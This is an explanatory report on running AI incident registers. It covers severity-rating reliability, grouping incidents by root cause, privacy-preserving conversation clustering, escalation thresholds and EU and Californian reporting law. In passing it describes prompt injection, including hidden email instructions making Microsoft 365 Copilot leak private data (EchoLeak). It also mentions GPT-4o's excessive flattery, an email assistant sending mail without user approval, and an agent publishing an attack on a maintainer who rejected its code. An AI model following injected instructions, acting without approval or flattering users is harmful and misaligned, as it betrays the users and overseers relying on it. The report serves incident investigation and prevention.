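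*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a better test and recommends using at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the LLM agrees with the remaining people at least about as well as the person left out does. The LLM can do slightly worse than that person because it is cheaper. It passes the test if it meets this standard for at least half of the people.

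That test requires the same people to rate every item, which is awkward for a company whose reviewers work in shifts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method repeatedly draws a sample of items with at least three human ratings each, replaces one human rating per item with the LLM's, and measures how much overall disagreement rises. By default, the LLM passes if the rise is no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. About 100 items are often enough. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, the models passed in 35% of combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. The results depended mainly on the task, so a model that sorts incidents by type well may not score their severity well.

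Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when agreement between human raters is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgment for a model to reproduce. The two reviewers' kappa of 0.31 is not far above that level, although MIT's measure differs from the one Omar and colleagues use. Even a model that matched the two reviewers would be matching people who often disagreed with each other.

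### Disagreement among security and medical staff

Professionals also disagree when they use older, better-tested scales. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 196 people who used CVSS at work and had an average of 6.5 years' experience. Each scored four security flaws from written descriptions. They split roughly 60 to 40 on one input to the score, whether a flaw affects components beyond the vulnerable one, for every flaw where the team analysed that input.

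A single input can change the severity label. The invented company's website flaw scored 6.5, or "medium", because the attack works only if the victim clicks a link. For a similar flaw in the survey, 24% of participants said the victim didn't need to do anything. That answer changes a value in the formula from 0.62 to 0.85, which raises the company's flaw to 7.5, or "high".

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same flaws, and 68% gave at least one flaw a different severity label. Of the 118 repeated scores, 27 went up and 24 went down. Neither years of experience nor attending an official course measurably affected accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. Around 30% had never read them.

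Hospitals have the closest equivalent to an AI incident register, because their staff also rate how badly an event hurt someone. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) reports two surveys in which hospital safety managers rated written scenarios on a US government scale. Agreement (kappa) was 0.51 for one version of the scale and 0.47 for the next, and reached 0.58 among more experienced raters. In three of nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of respondents chose the same level. With the newer version, respondents had trouble telling moderate harm from mild or severe harm.

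Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) found much lower agreement in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*. They gave nine scenarios to 287 nurses at two South Korean hospitals, and the overall kappa was 0.21. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 nurses chose moderate harm, 66 chose severe harm and 103 chose the top level, which the scale reserves for events that may have contributed to a death. Some nurses may have rated the harm that could have occurred rather than the harm that did.

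Raters agree more on cases at the extremes of a severity scale. In *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, nine clinicians rated 400 cases after a training session. Their kappa was 0.51, and they agreed most on deaths and least on mild harm. Raters of incidents in an AI register will probably also disagree most in the middle of the scale, where a company often sets its threshold for urgent action.

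### The effect on a severity trend

The invented company had two incidents at level 4 or 5 last quarter and four this quarter. Suppose all the company's scores are correct, and a second reviewer rescores both quarters with a 20% chance of getting each score wrong, always by one level and equally often too high or too low. This reviewer would have about a one in seven chance of finding no increase in serious incidents. If the error rate were 40%, a little below the share of repeated scores that changed in the CVSS survey, the chance would be nearly one in four.

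Even when reviewers make errors in both directions, careless scoring tends to inflate the number of serious incidents, because there are usually more incidents just below a threshold than just above it. This quarter the company has eight incidents at level 3 and three at level 4. If a reviewer scored 10% of each group on the wrong side of the threshold between them, the count of serious incidents would on average wrongly gain 0.8 and lose 0.3.

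A larger register would reduce the random part of this error, but it would not correct for a change in standards. Suppose the company switches to a new model this quarter, and the new model gives a 4 to one in four of the incidents that the old one would have given a 3. The company would report six serious incidents instead of four. This false increase of two is as large as the real one, and it would be just as large in percentage terms in a register of 10,000 incidents.

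The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that toxic and malicious content has become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. A change of model is unlikely to explain the whole trend, since the tracker is much younger than seven years and rated the older incidents retrospectively. But the severity levels in this category are defined by words such as "moderately offensive", and later news reports may describe the harm in more detail. In spot-checks in 2025, Mylius found that around 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from the one a person would give, more often where severity is defined by words than by numbers. MIT should have people blindly score a sample of early and recent incidents in this category before anyone relies on the trend.

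### Making scores more consistent

General training seems to do little to improve agreement. Nearly all the nurses in the study by Lee and colleagues had received patient safety training, and the clinicians who rated 400 cases had been taught to use that scale. Practice on shared cases looks more promising. In a study of prescribing errors in children, *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists classified the same patient records and met to discuss their differences. Before they started working on their own, each had a kappa of at least 0.76 on severity with the most experienced reviewer. A second check a year later gave a kappa of 1.0. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of this agreement may be due to the pharmacists or the cases.

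The invented company could do the same with 20 or 30 anchor cases, which are past incidents with an agreed score and a written reason for it. Most should be hard to score, such as six hours in an emergency department or a panic attack that needed no treatment. New reviewers would score the cases without seeing the answers, and everyone would keep the answers at hand afterwards. Wunder and colleagues found that consulting documents helped, which suggests that the scoring form itself should show the relevant examples.

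Numerical thresholds help if the reports contain the numbers. "Lasting injury" could mean one that continues after six months, and "hospital stay" could require a night in a ward. Lee's nurses used a scale that defined "permanent" harm as harm lasting more than a year, but their kappa for duration was only 0.28. Many chose "unknown", probably because the scenario didn't give enough information to decide. Rewriting a scale doesn't always improve agreement either. When the US hospital scale changed, agreement rose for some scenarios and fell for others, so a company should try new wording on its anchor cases before adopting it.

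Measuring how much reviewers disagree in practice requires blind double scoring, in which a second reviewer scores the same reports without seeing the first scores. Reviewers who see the first score tend to confirm it. In *Getting the whole story*, a study of patient complaints and staff reports, a second researcher coded about a tenth of the reports, and the weighted kappa for level of harm was 0.63. The calculation left out reports with too little information about harm, which are usually the hardest to score.

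Double-scoring a tenth of the invented company's incidents would cover only six per quarter. The company would do better to double-score all 12 incidents at level 3 or above, plus a random dozen from levels 1 and 2. Without the random dozen, a serious incident that the first reviewer scored as a 1 would have no chance of a second review. The company should weight the results by how many incidents each group represents before calculating an overall kappa, and it will need several quarters of data for a useful estimate.

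When two scores differ, the reviewers should discuss the case, and if they still disagree, a third person should decide the score. *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* describes how physicians reviewed 369 cases to decide whether medical care had caused a bad outcome. Kappa between pairs of reviewers rose from between 0.14 and 0.33 to between 0.62 and 0.76 after they re-rated cases. Reviewers can therefore come to agree, but they may agree on the wrong answer, since a confident colleague can talk others into a mistake. The register should use the adjudicated score but keep the two original scores, because only those can be used to measure how well reviewers agree.

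A company that scores incidents with an LLM should also use a fixed model version and prompt, and store both with every score. In April 2025, Mylius's tool used "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", so a new release could change its scores even if nobody changed the tool. In MIT's pilot, some models agreed with the consensus on EU risk level, while others given the same instructions and incidents did worse than chance.

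When the company replaces that version, because the supplier is retiring it or the company wants a better one, it should run the old and new versions on the anchor cases and on some human-scored incidents not used to write the prompt. If the scores shift, the company should rescore its old incidents with the new version before drawing any trend. MIT plans to take this approach by reclassifying the whole AIID with its new model and instructions. If rescoring everything is impossible, the company can start a new series and mark the break on the chart.

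If an experienced reviewer leaves, the replacement should score a sample of last year's incidents without seeing the old scores. The company can then tell whether a shift in severity scores comes from the new reviewer's scoring habits or from a change in its chatbot.

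## Grouping different incidents by their cause

If five of the invented company's 60 incidents come from one fault, a single repair could prevent a sixth. Grouping incidents by cause also makes it easier to notice when a fault returns after a repair. A group of minor incidents may need a senior manager's attention even if none of them would on its own.

Unlike variants, which must involve the same system, the incidents in a cluster can come from several products that share a faulty component.

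### Topic, harm, mechanism and root cause

Analysts can group incidents by topic, by harm, by mechanism (how the system went wrong) or by root cause (the underlying fault that allowed it). These groupings can differ completely. Suppose the invented company receives three complaints:

| | Adult's painkiller | Child's painkiller | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The chatbot recommended twice the safe dose | The chatbot recommended twice the safe dose | The chatbot promised a refund that the shop no longer offers |
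| Topic | Medicine | Medicine | Shopping |
| Harm | Physical | Physical | Financial |
| Mechanism | It quoted an outdated document | It read the child's weight in pounds as kilograms | It quoted an outdated document |
| Root cause | A failed job stopped updating the document index | No step checks the units | A failed job stopped updating the document index |

The two painkiller complaints have the same wording but different causes. Repairing the index would prevent further incidents like the adult's dose and the refund, but the chatbot would still misread children's weights.

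An incident's symptoms can be misleading about its cause. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems made of several AI components. In one, a scheduled job changed the embedding model that indexed a company's documents but not the one that handled users' questions. The search tool then returned irrelevant documents, and the text generator wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. To that user, it would have looked like an ordinary case of a chatbot making things up, but adjusting the text generator would not have fixed it.

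Public taxonomies often classify harm rather than cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists CSET's taxonomy and MIT's risk domains as classifying harm, and MIT's causal taxonomy as classifying cause. But the causal taxonomy covers only who or what caused the event, whether it was intentional and when it happened, and an engineer needs much more than that to find a fault.

People can also label an incident by its harm instead of its cause. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), two annotators classified 20 incidents and agreed on all of them. In two of the incidents, a chatbot had invented legal advice or citations. The mechanism belonged in one class and the legal liability in another, and both annotators chose the class for the liability. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the labels identify causes.

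The simplest solution is to record symptoms and causes in separate fields. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of open-source models, lists 33 symptoms and 27 root causes separately. Agreement between annotators was above 0.92 on both lists.

### Assigning causes from a fixed list

A reviewer or an LLM can read each incident record and pick a cause from a fixed list. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 11 causes for incidents involving AI agents, including untrusted instructions, acting on the wrong target and fabrication. Two labellers assigned a root cause and other labels to 252 incidents. They disagreed on at least one label for 134 incidents, and an LLM settled the disagreements.

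Agreement can be much higher when engineers have already investigated the incidents. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used a written rulebook to sort 156 production incidents into four broad causes. When the team relabelled 31 of them, kappa was 0.89. In *TSGuard* (2025), three senior engineers compared an LLM's labels for 50 incidents with the verified causes in the resolution reports, and all three confirmed 48 of the labels.

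These results show that people and LLMs can put a known cause into the right category. They are weak evidence that either could find the cause of a new incident. The TSGuard study excluded tickets with no clear root cause, and many incidents in a new register would lack one.

### The OWASP study

A much larger study tested a fixed list on public records, which seldom include the results of an investigation. The list was OWASP's "Top 10" of security risks in LLM applications, which is based mainly on practitioners' votes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared the experts' ranking with one derived from 6,639 incidents. Lambros and Wilson both lead the Top 10 project, but the study is not an official OWASP publication.

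Three public databases of software vulnerabilities supplied 6,297 of the records, and the AIAAIC Repository, which covers social harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, supplied 342. Many of the vulnerability records would count as hazards under the definitions used here, because they can describe flaws that have never harmed anyone.

Three LLMs (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) independently assigned each record to one of 20 candidate risks or marked it as outside the list. The models' consensus was that 2,394 records fitted none of the 20. One reviewer then labelled 1,200 records without seeing the models' answers, and made a final decision on each after seeing them. The reviewer overruled the consensus on 553 of the 1,200 (46%). There was no second reviewer, so it is unknown how often another expert would have agreed with those decisions.

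Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that hijack a model) to 13% for weaknesses in embeddings and the databases that store them. Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model to correct the counts for such errors. In its simplest form, the correction is

true incidents ≈ labelled incidents × precision / recall

If the LLMs put 100 records in a category with 13% precision, only 13 belong there. If those 13 are half of the real cases, the category should contain 26 records.

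The correction is much less reliable for social harms. All 323 labels that the team checked by hand to measure precision were on security records. For social harms, the statistical model initially treated any precision between 0 and 100% as equally likely. For 16 of the 20 categories, it also assumed that the LLMs found only about 1% of the real cases. At that rate, one correct label would represent 100 incidents, so the corrected number depends far more on the assumption than on the data.

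Misinformation ranked second in the incident data but 13th among the experts. Many of the misinformation records came from the AIAAIC Repository, where nobody had measured precision. Prompt injection ranked first among the experts but 12th in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson suggest that active defences keep successful attacks rare.

Overall, the weighted kappa between the experts' ranking and the ranking from incident data was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two may agree no better than chance. This kappa does not measure how often the three LLMs agreed with each other.

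Incidents are hard to label partly because the categories overlap. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits "misinformation", "weaponized LLM abuse" and "cross-modal safety bypass", which describe the content, the attacker's intent and the medium respectively. A better labeller can't remove this overlap. A company's list should contain only causes, with a written rule for telling apart any two that are easy to confuse, and with "other" and "unknown" as options.

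### Letting an algorithm form the groups

A fixed list of causes can't reveal one that nobody thought to include. Instead, software can group incidents whose descriptions have similar embeddings, and people can then name and check the groups.

The common clustering algorithm *k*-means requires the analyst to choose the number of groups and assigns every incident to the nearest group, even when the fit is poor. Density-based clustering finds regions where incidents are crowded together and leaves isolated incidents unassigned. HDBSCAN, the usual version, measures how far each incident is from its nearest neighbours. It then gradually shortens the distance at which incidents count as close, so that large groups split into smaller ones, and keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of distances.

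The analyst sets the minimum number of incidents in a cluster. Suppose 12 incidents form well-separated groups of five, four and two, with one incident on its own. With a minimum of two, the software finds three clusters and leaves one incident unassigned. With a minimum of four, it finds two clusters and leaves three unassigned. Another setting determines how many neighbours an incident needs before its surroundings count as crowded. Raising it usually leaves more incidents unassigned.

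In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in unusual detail how much such choices matter. They examined notes that three commercial AI scribes drafted from recordings or transcripts of medical consultations, and verified 618 errors. They computed an embedding of each error's description, reduced it to 15 dimensions and clustered the results with HDBSCAN, using a minimum cluster size of ten. An LLM read the 20 descriptions nearest each cluster's centre and gave the cluster a name.

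| Run | Clusters | Errors left unassigned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Published settings | 17 | 55 |
| Same settings, two other random seeds | 20 and 21 | – |
| 24 combinations of settings | 17 to 54 | 33 to 119 |

To compare the runs with different seeds, the team used the adjusted Rand index. It measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together, and corrects for chance:

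(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (maximum agreement − chance agreement)

Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0. The three runs averaged 0.727, so changing the seed preserved most of the structure but shifted many cluster boundaries. The largest cluster, 111 omissions of allergies and medication, stayed whole in only one of the 24 combinations of settings. If a company identified its "biggest cause" from one run, that result could depend on the settings it chose.

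Stable clusters don't necessarily group incidents by cause. Fox and colleagues planned to file each cluster under a type of failure if at least 60% of its members already had that label, but no cluster reached 60%. They conclude that the clusters group similar clinical situations. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) had a similar result with the AIID's news reports, where the clearest clusters were topics such as self-driving cars and deepfakes. A company can reduce this problem, but only if someone knows what went wrong in each incident. It can then cluster one-sentence descriptions of the failure that leave out the subject of the conversation.

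The size of a cluster can also mislead. All 18 errors in one of Fox's clusters, about relatives' illnesses, came from a single consultation. A company should therefore show the number of independent events next to each cluster's size.

The unassigned incidents also need to be read, because 37 of the 55 unassigned errors in Fox's data had the highest severity grade. *AgentCompass* (2025), a tool for finding recurring errors in AI agents, moves unassigned errors into the most suitable cluster if the probability of membership is high enough. In a safety register, they should stay unassigned, because an incident that resembles no other may be the first sign of a new fault.

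The method found an error that fitted none of the published categories. In one consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. Notes from two of the products recorded the thumb splint as applied. A reviewer with a fixed list would probably have put this error in a category that didn't fit.

The invented company doesn't need an algorithm for 60 incidents, which one person can read in a day or two. With Fox's minimum of ten incidents per cluster, an algorithm could find at most six clusters. The company should use a fixed list of causes for the register and run clustering on its thousands of alerts and minor complaints. If engineers confirm that a new cluster has a shared cause, they can add that cause to the list.

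### The evidence a cause label needs

Someone has to check a proposed cause against the system's records, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes three kinds of factor that can contribute to an incident and the evidence for each.

| Factors | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, the code that connects the model to its tools | Change logs, system documentation, logs from each component |
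| Contextual | A vague request, a broken tool, a web page with hostile instructions | The user's prompts, the material the agent read, the tool's version, state and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Overlooking a file, misunderstanding a request, choosing a bad plan, carrying out a plan incorrectly | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

"Cognitive" is only a label for visible failures, and Ezell and colleagues don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

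Public reports rarely include this evidence. In 2025, security researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public record of this flaw, known as EchoLeak, that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had classified them as the user's own request or had identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. These two failures might well need different repairs.

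Internal evidence can disappear too. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and stored nothing under its agreements with some business customers. A pattern may take months to emerge, so a company should save the relevant logs, model version and tool outputs as soon as it accepts an incident, and restrict access to them. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation needs them.

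A model's written reasoning is useful but can misrepresent how it reached its answer. The best check is to recreate the incident, then remove the suspected cause. Suppose engineers ask the painkiller question 50 times with the old document index and get a dangerous dose 40 times. They then repeat the test, changing only the index to the updated version, and get a dangerous dose once. This is strong evidence that the old index contributed, so they can change the cause's label in the register from "suspected" to "confirmed". The one remaining failure suggests that the index wasn't the only factor.

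### When several causes combine

Critics often object that the phrase "root cause" implies there is only one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to the company, several changes had each looked beneficial, but together they may have made the model more flattering. If an investigator had been required to record only one of those changes as the cause, the record would have been misleading.

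Assigning each incident a single cause means it is counted once in the statistics, and it forces investigators to commit to one explanation. But the statistics then depend on the rule for choosing that cause. When two causes fit, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* uses the one closest to the agent's decision. A company that followed a similar rule would tend to record faults in the agent's behaviour rather than a rushed launch or a missing review, even if the latter were easier for it to fix.

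Ezell and colleagues instead describe a chain of causes, as investigators do in aviation. For example, a web page might trick an agent into sending out private data because the developer didn't filter the agent's inputs well enough and the customer didn't block untrusted sites. Recording both causes shows two ways to prevent the next incident.

The invented company could record something as a contributing factor if removing it would probably have prevented the harm or made it milder. It should also record two faults that were each enough to cause the harm, even though removing only one would have changed nothing. The factors need to be specific, because "insufficient testing" would fit almost every incident and wouldn't help engineers decide what to repair.

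### Clustering private conversations

The register contains only the harms that someone noticed. To find unnoticed harms with the same cause, the company would have to search its 40 million conversations, many of which contain medical, financial or family secrets.

Anthropic built a system for this kind of search, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works as follows:

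1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software computes embeddings of the answers and groups them with *k*-means.
3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model names and summarises each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any group that still reveals private information.

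Clio placed 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations in the right broad category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so processing all of the invented company's conversations for the quarter would cost around $20,000 at 2024 prices.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only the grouped results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from those results and failed. However, in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested a local copy of the system and found that a targeted user's data can still leak through such layers of protection.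 They call for formal guarantees.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, offer such a guarantee, known as differential privacy. Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any published result only within a fixed limit:

P(result with the conversation) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(result without it) + *δ*

If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is close to zero, including a conversation makes any result at most about 11% more likely. Urania achieves this by adding random noise to the clustering and the counts, and by writing its summaries from common keywords instead of the conversations. The guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so it is weaker for a person who had 50. A Google team has since used the method on real requests to create and edit images (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?*, 2026).

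Both systems hide small groups to protect users, but this can also hide serious incidents, which often come in small groups. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and allows results to be linked to accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results. The invented company could do the same for its incident team and give everyone else results from the protected version.

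Staff should also interpret the clusters cautiously. Anthropic warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. Cluster names tend to overstate harm, and a second run on the same data produces different clusters. To measure how common a problem is, the company should define it, have a model check each conversation for it, and test the model's answers on conversations that people are allowed to read.

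### A cause table

The invented company can summarise what it knows about causes in one table. This is how it might look on 31 December, at the end of the quarter:

| Contributing factor | Evidence | Incidents | Highest severity | First | Latest | Fix | Incidents after fix |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|---:|
| Document index out of date | Confirmed | 6 | 4 | 5 Oct | 12 Nov | Released 14 Nov | 0 |
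| Medical safety filter fails in long conversations | Suspected | 9 | 5 | 9 Oct | 18 Dec | In testing | – |
| Email assistant can send without the user's approval | Confirmed | 5 | 3 | 14 Oct | 11 Dec | Released 20 Nov, reopened 11 Dec | 2 |
| Faulty update mixed up accounts | Confirmed | 1 | 3 | 21 Oct | 21 Oct | Released 21 Oct | 0 |
| Unknown | – | 42 | 4 | 2 Oct | 29 Dec | – | – |

The rows add up to 63 because three of the 60 incidents involved both the outdated index and the failed filter. The account mix-up caused only one incident, but the table includes it so that staff will recognise it if it happens again. The "unknown" row is the largest, and leaving it out would greatly overstate how much the company knows about the causes of its incidents.

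The dates mark when the harm began, not when someone reported it. If a user complains in December about a dose the chatbot recommended on 3 November, the incident belongs in the index row but doesn't count as a recurrence.

The company should investigate the two email incidents after 20 November before anyone writes another fix. The users may have been running an old version of the assistant, the fix may not have covered one way of sending email, or the engineers may have misidentified the cause. Before treating any fix as a success, the company should also consider how much people have used the feature since, because zero recurrences is weaker evidence if few people have used it.

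## Severity thresholds that trigger escalation and reports to authorities

The invented company suspects that its medical safety filter contributed to nine incidents over ten weeks, including a death. During that time, someone should have been required to decide whether the chatbot should keep answering medical questions. Escalation rules set who makes that decision and how soon.

### From a severity level to an action

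How fast a company responds should depend on urgency as well as severity. The invented company therefore sets two time limits for each severity level, one for harm that may be continuing and one for harm that has stopped. An incident's level is the higher of its realised and potential scores.

| Level | Who must know | If harm may be continuing | If harm has stopped | Who may act without asking |
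|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product team | One week | One week | Product manager can change the feature |
| 2 | Product team | Next working day | One week | Product manager can change the feature |
| 3 | Incident manager on call | 4 hours | Next working day | Incident manager can switch off the feature |
| 4 | Also the head of safety and a lawyer | 30 minutes | 4 hours | Incident manager can withdraw the model version |
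| 5 | Also the chief executive | 15 minutes | 1 hour | Incident manager can shut down the whole service |

The painkiller complaint had a potential severity of 5 on Monday. The chatbot could have been giving other people the same advice, so the 15-minute limit applied. That is a strong response to one unverified complaint, but an incident manager could have switched off dosage advice that afternoon and restored it the next day if the complaint proved false.

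The incident manager needs the authority to stop the system without anyone else's approval. If only the chief executive can stop it, the harm continues until someone reaches them.

Anyone should be able to raise the severity level, but lowering it should require a written reason and the agreement of two people, at least one of them from outside the product team. The people who built a feature usually know most about it, but they also have the most to lose from an escalation. Once the harm stops, the company can move to the slower time limit without changing the severity score.

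RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* urges AI developers to establish clear escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. A useful rehearsal would be to call the incident manager on a Sunday night and measure how long it takes to switch off a test feature.

OpenAI's threshold for alerting the police came to public attention after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. According to Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, OpenAI had closed the attacker's account for violent activity but had not alerted the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold of credible and imminent risk. To judge whether that threshold was too high, one would also need to know how many other accounts OpenAI had closed for similar content, and how many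 of their owners never hurt anyone.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Some incidents must also go to the authorities. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes from Article 3(49):

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
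- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is much narrower. It covers developers of the most powerful models and four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

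| Rule | What to report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incidents, to national authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little or no practical effect yet |
| AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
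| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, for companies that signed it |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents, on terms broadly similar to California's | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

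The most natural reading of the Act after its July 2026 amendment is that nobody has to report under Article 73 until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring. The postponement does not include Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, but that article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the classification rules are in the postponed Section 1. For machinery, the duties will come through separate legislation that should apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

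Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must already comply with Article 55. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes Article 55. Article 55 has a separate reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The legal tests don't match a company's severity levels. If the invented company's chatbot caused one fatal overdose through bad advice, the incident would score 5 in the company's register. It would be a serious incident under the EU's definition, but SB 53 would not cover it, since nobody stole or altered the weights, lost control of the model or risked a catastrophe. A hiring tool that rejected one applicant because of her religion might score only 2 internally and still be a serious incident in the EU. Staff should answer the legal questions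 at intake, whatever the score.

The deadlines can also start before a careful investigation is finished. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, the 15 days start when the provider or the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the serious incident. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was a cause.

If the painkiller incident had fallen under Article 73, waiting for the medical records would have made the company's report almost two weeks late. The lawyer's letter about the hospital stay arrived after two weeks, and the records confirmed the stay four weeks later. The article allows an incomplete first report, so the company could have sent the letter's allegations first and added the records later. The deadline would still have applied if the company had lowered the incident's internal severity level.

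Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later work on the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. Engineers who want to experiment with the faulty filter should notify the authority early and save a copy of the original version before they start.

For AI in medical devices, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other laws. A death caused by a diagnostic device would normally be reported under the medical device rules instead.

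### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know when an incident should go beyond national authorities to an international response. They reviewed AI laws and the rules of other industries, narrowed 27 candidate considerations down to eight criteria, and arranged them in a flowchart:

1. Was AI a cause? If not, discard the incident.
2. Is the system in scope?
3. Has the AI given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model without confirmed containment, or has the developer lost the ability to intervene? If so, escalate at once.
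4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has any category of harm reached level 4 or 5 on the MIT severity scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has the harm reached two or more countries, or is it spreading across borders in a way that is irreversible or needs action abroad? If so, escalate.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
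8. Was there a near miss that would have reached level 4 or 5 and could happen with other developers' systems? If so, send an alert. Otherwise discard the incident.

They then worked through ten cases, mostly from the AI Incident Database.

| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Severity 4 |
| Grok users made sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 countries |
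| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed its database | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm spreading across borders |
| An AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe if repeated at scale |
| Alleged plot to use ricin in India | Discard | No established AI involvement |
| Israel's military used AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
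| OpenAI allegedly did not alert police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting | Discard | AI not shown to be a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The Moltbook case shows why potential severity matters, because a rule based only on realised harm would not have triggered escalation. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to handle money. The platform fixed the flaw within hours, so the realised harm scored only 2 to 3, but criminals could have raised it to 4 or 5.

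Two of the three discards don't follow from the flowchart. The team discarded the military case, whose severity they estimated at 5, as out of scope, but criterion 2 excludes no domains. They also discarded the ricin plot, in which the AI's role was unknown, although criterion 1 requires keeping such cases provisionally until the evidence is clearer. With confirmed AI help, the plot would have triggered immediate escalation. The team suggests a "hold for investigation" status for suspected weapons cases, which would be sensible in an internal register too.

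The team chose the ten cases to cover different kinds of risk. The cases can reveal faults in the rules, but not how often the rules would work. The team acknowledges that other assessors might have made different judgments.

### Whether the severity threshold worked

Gomez and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the deepfake and psychological harm cases. In one passage, they say the severity threshold caught the deepfakes once the team had assessed them in aggregate. In another, they say that neither case reached level 4 in any category and that both escalated because of cross-border spread. Their results table lists an aggregate severity of 3 for the deepfakes and 4 for psychological harm, but they later rate the deepfakes at 4 to 5.

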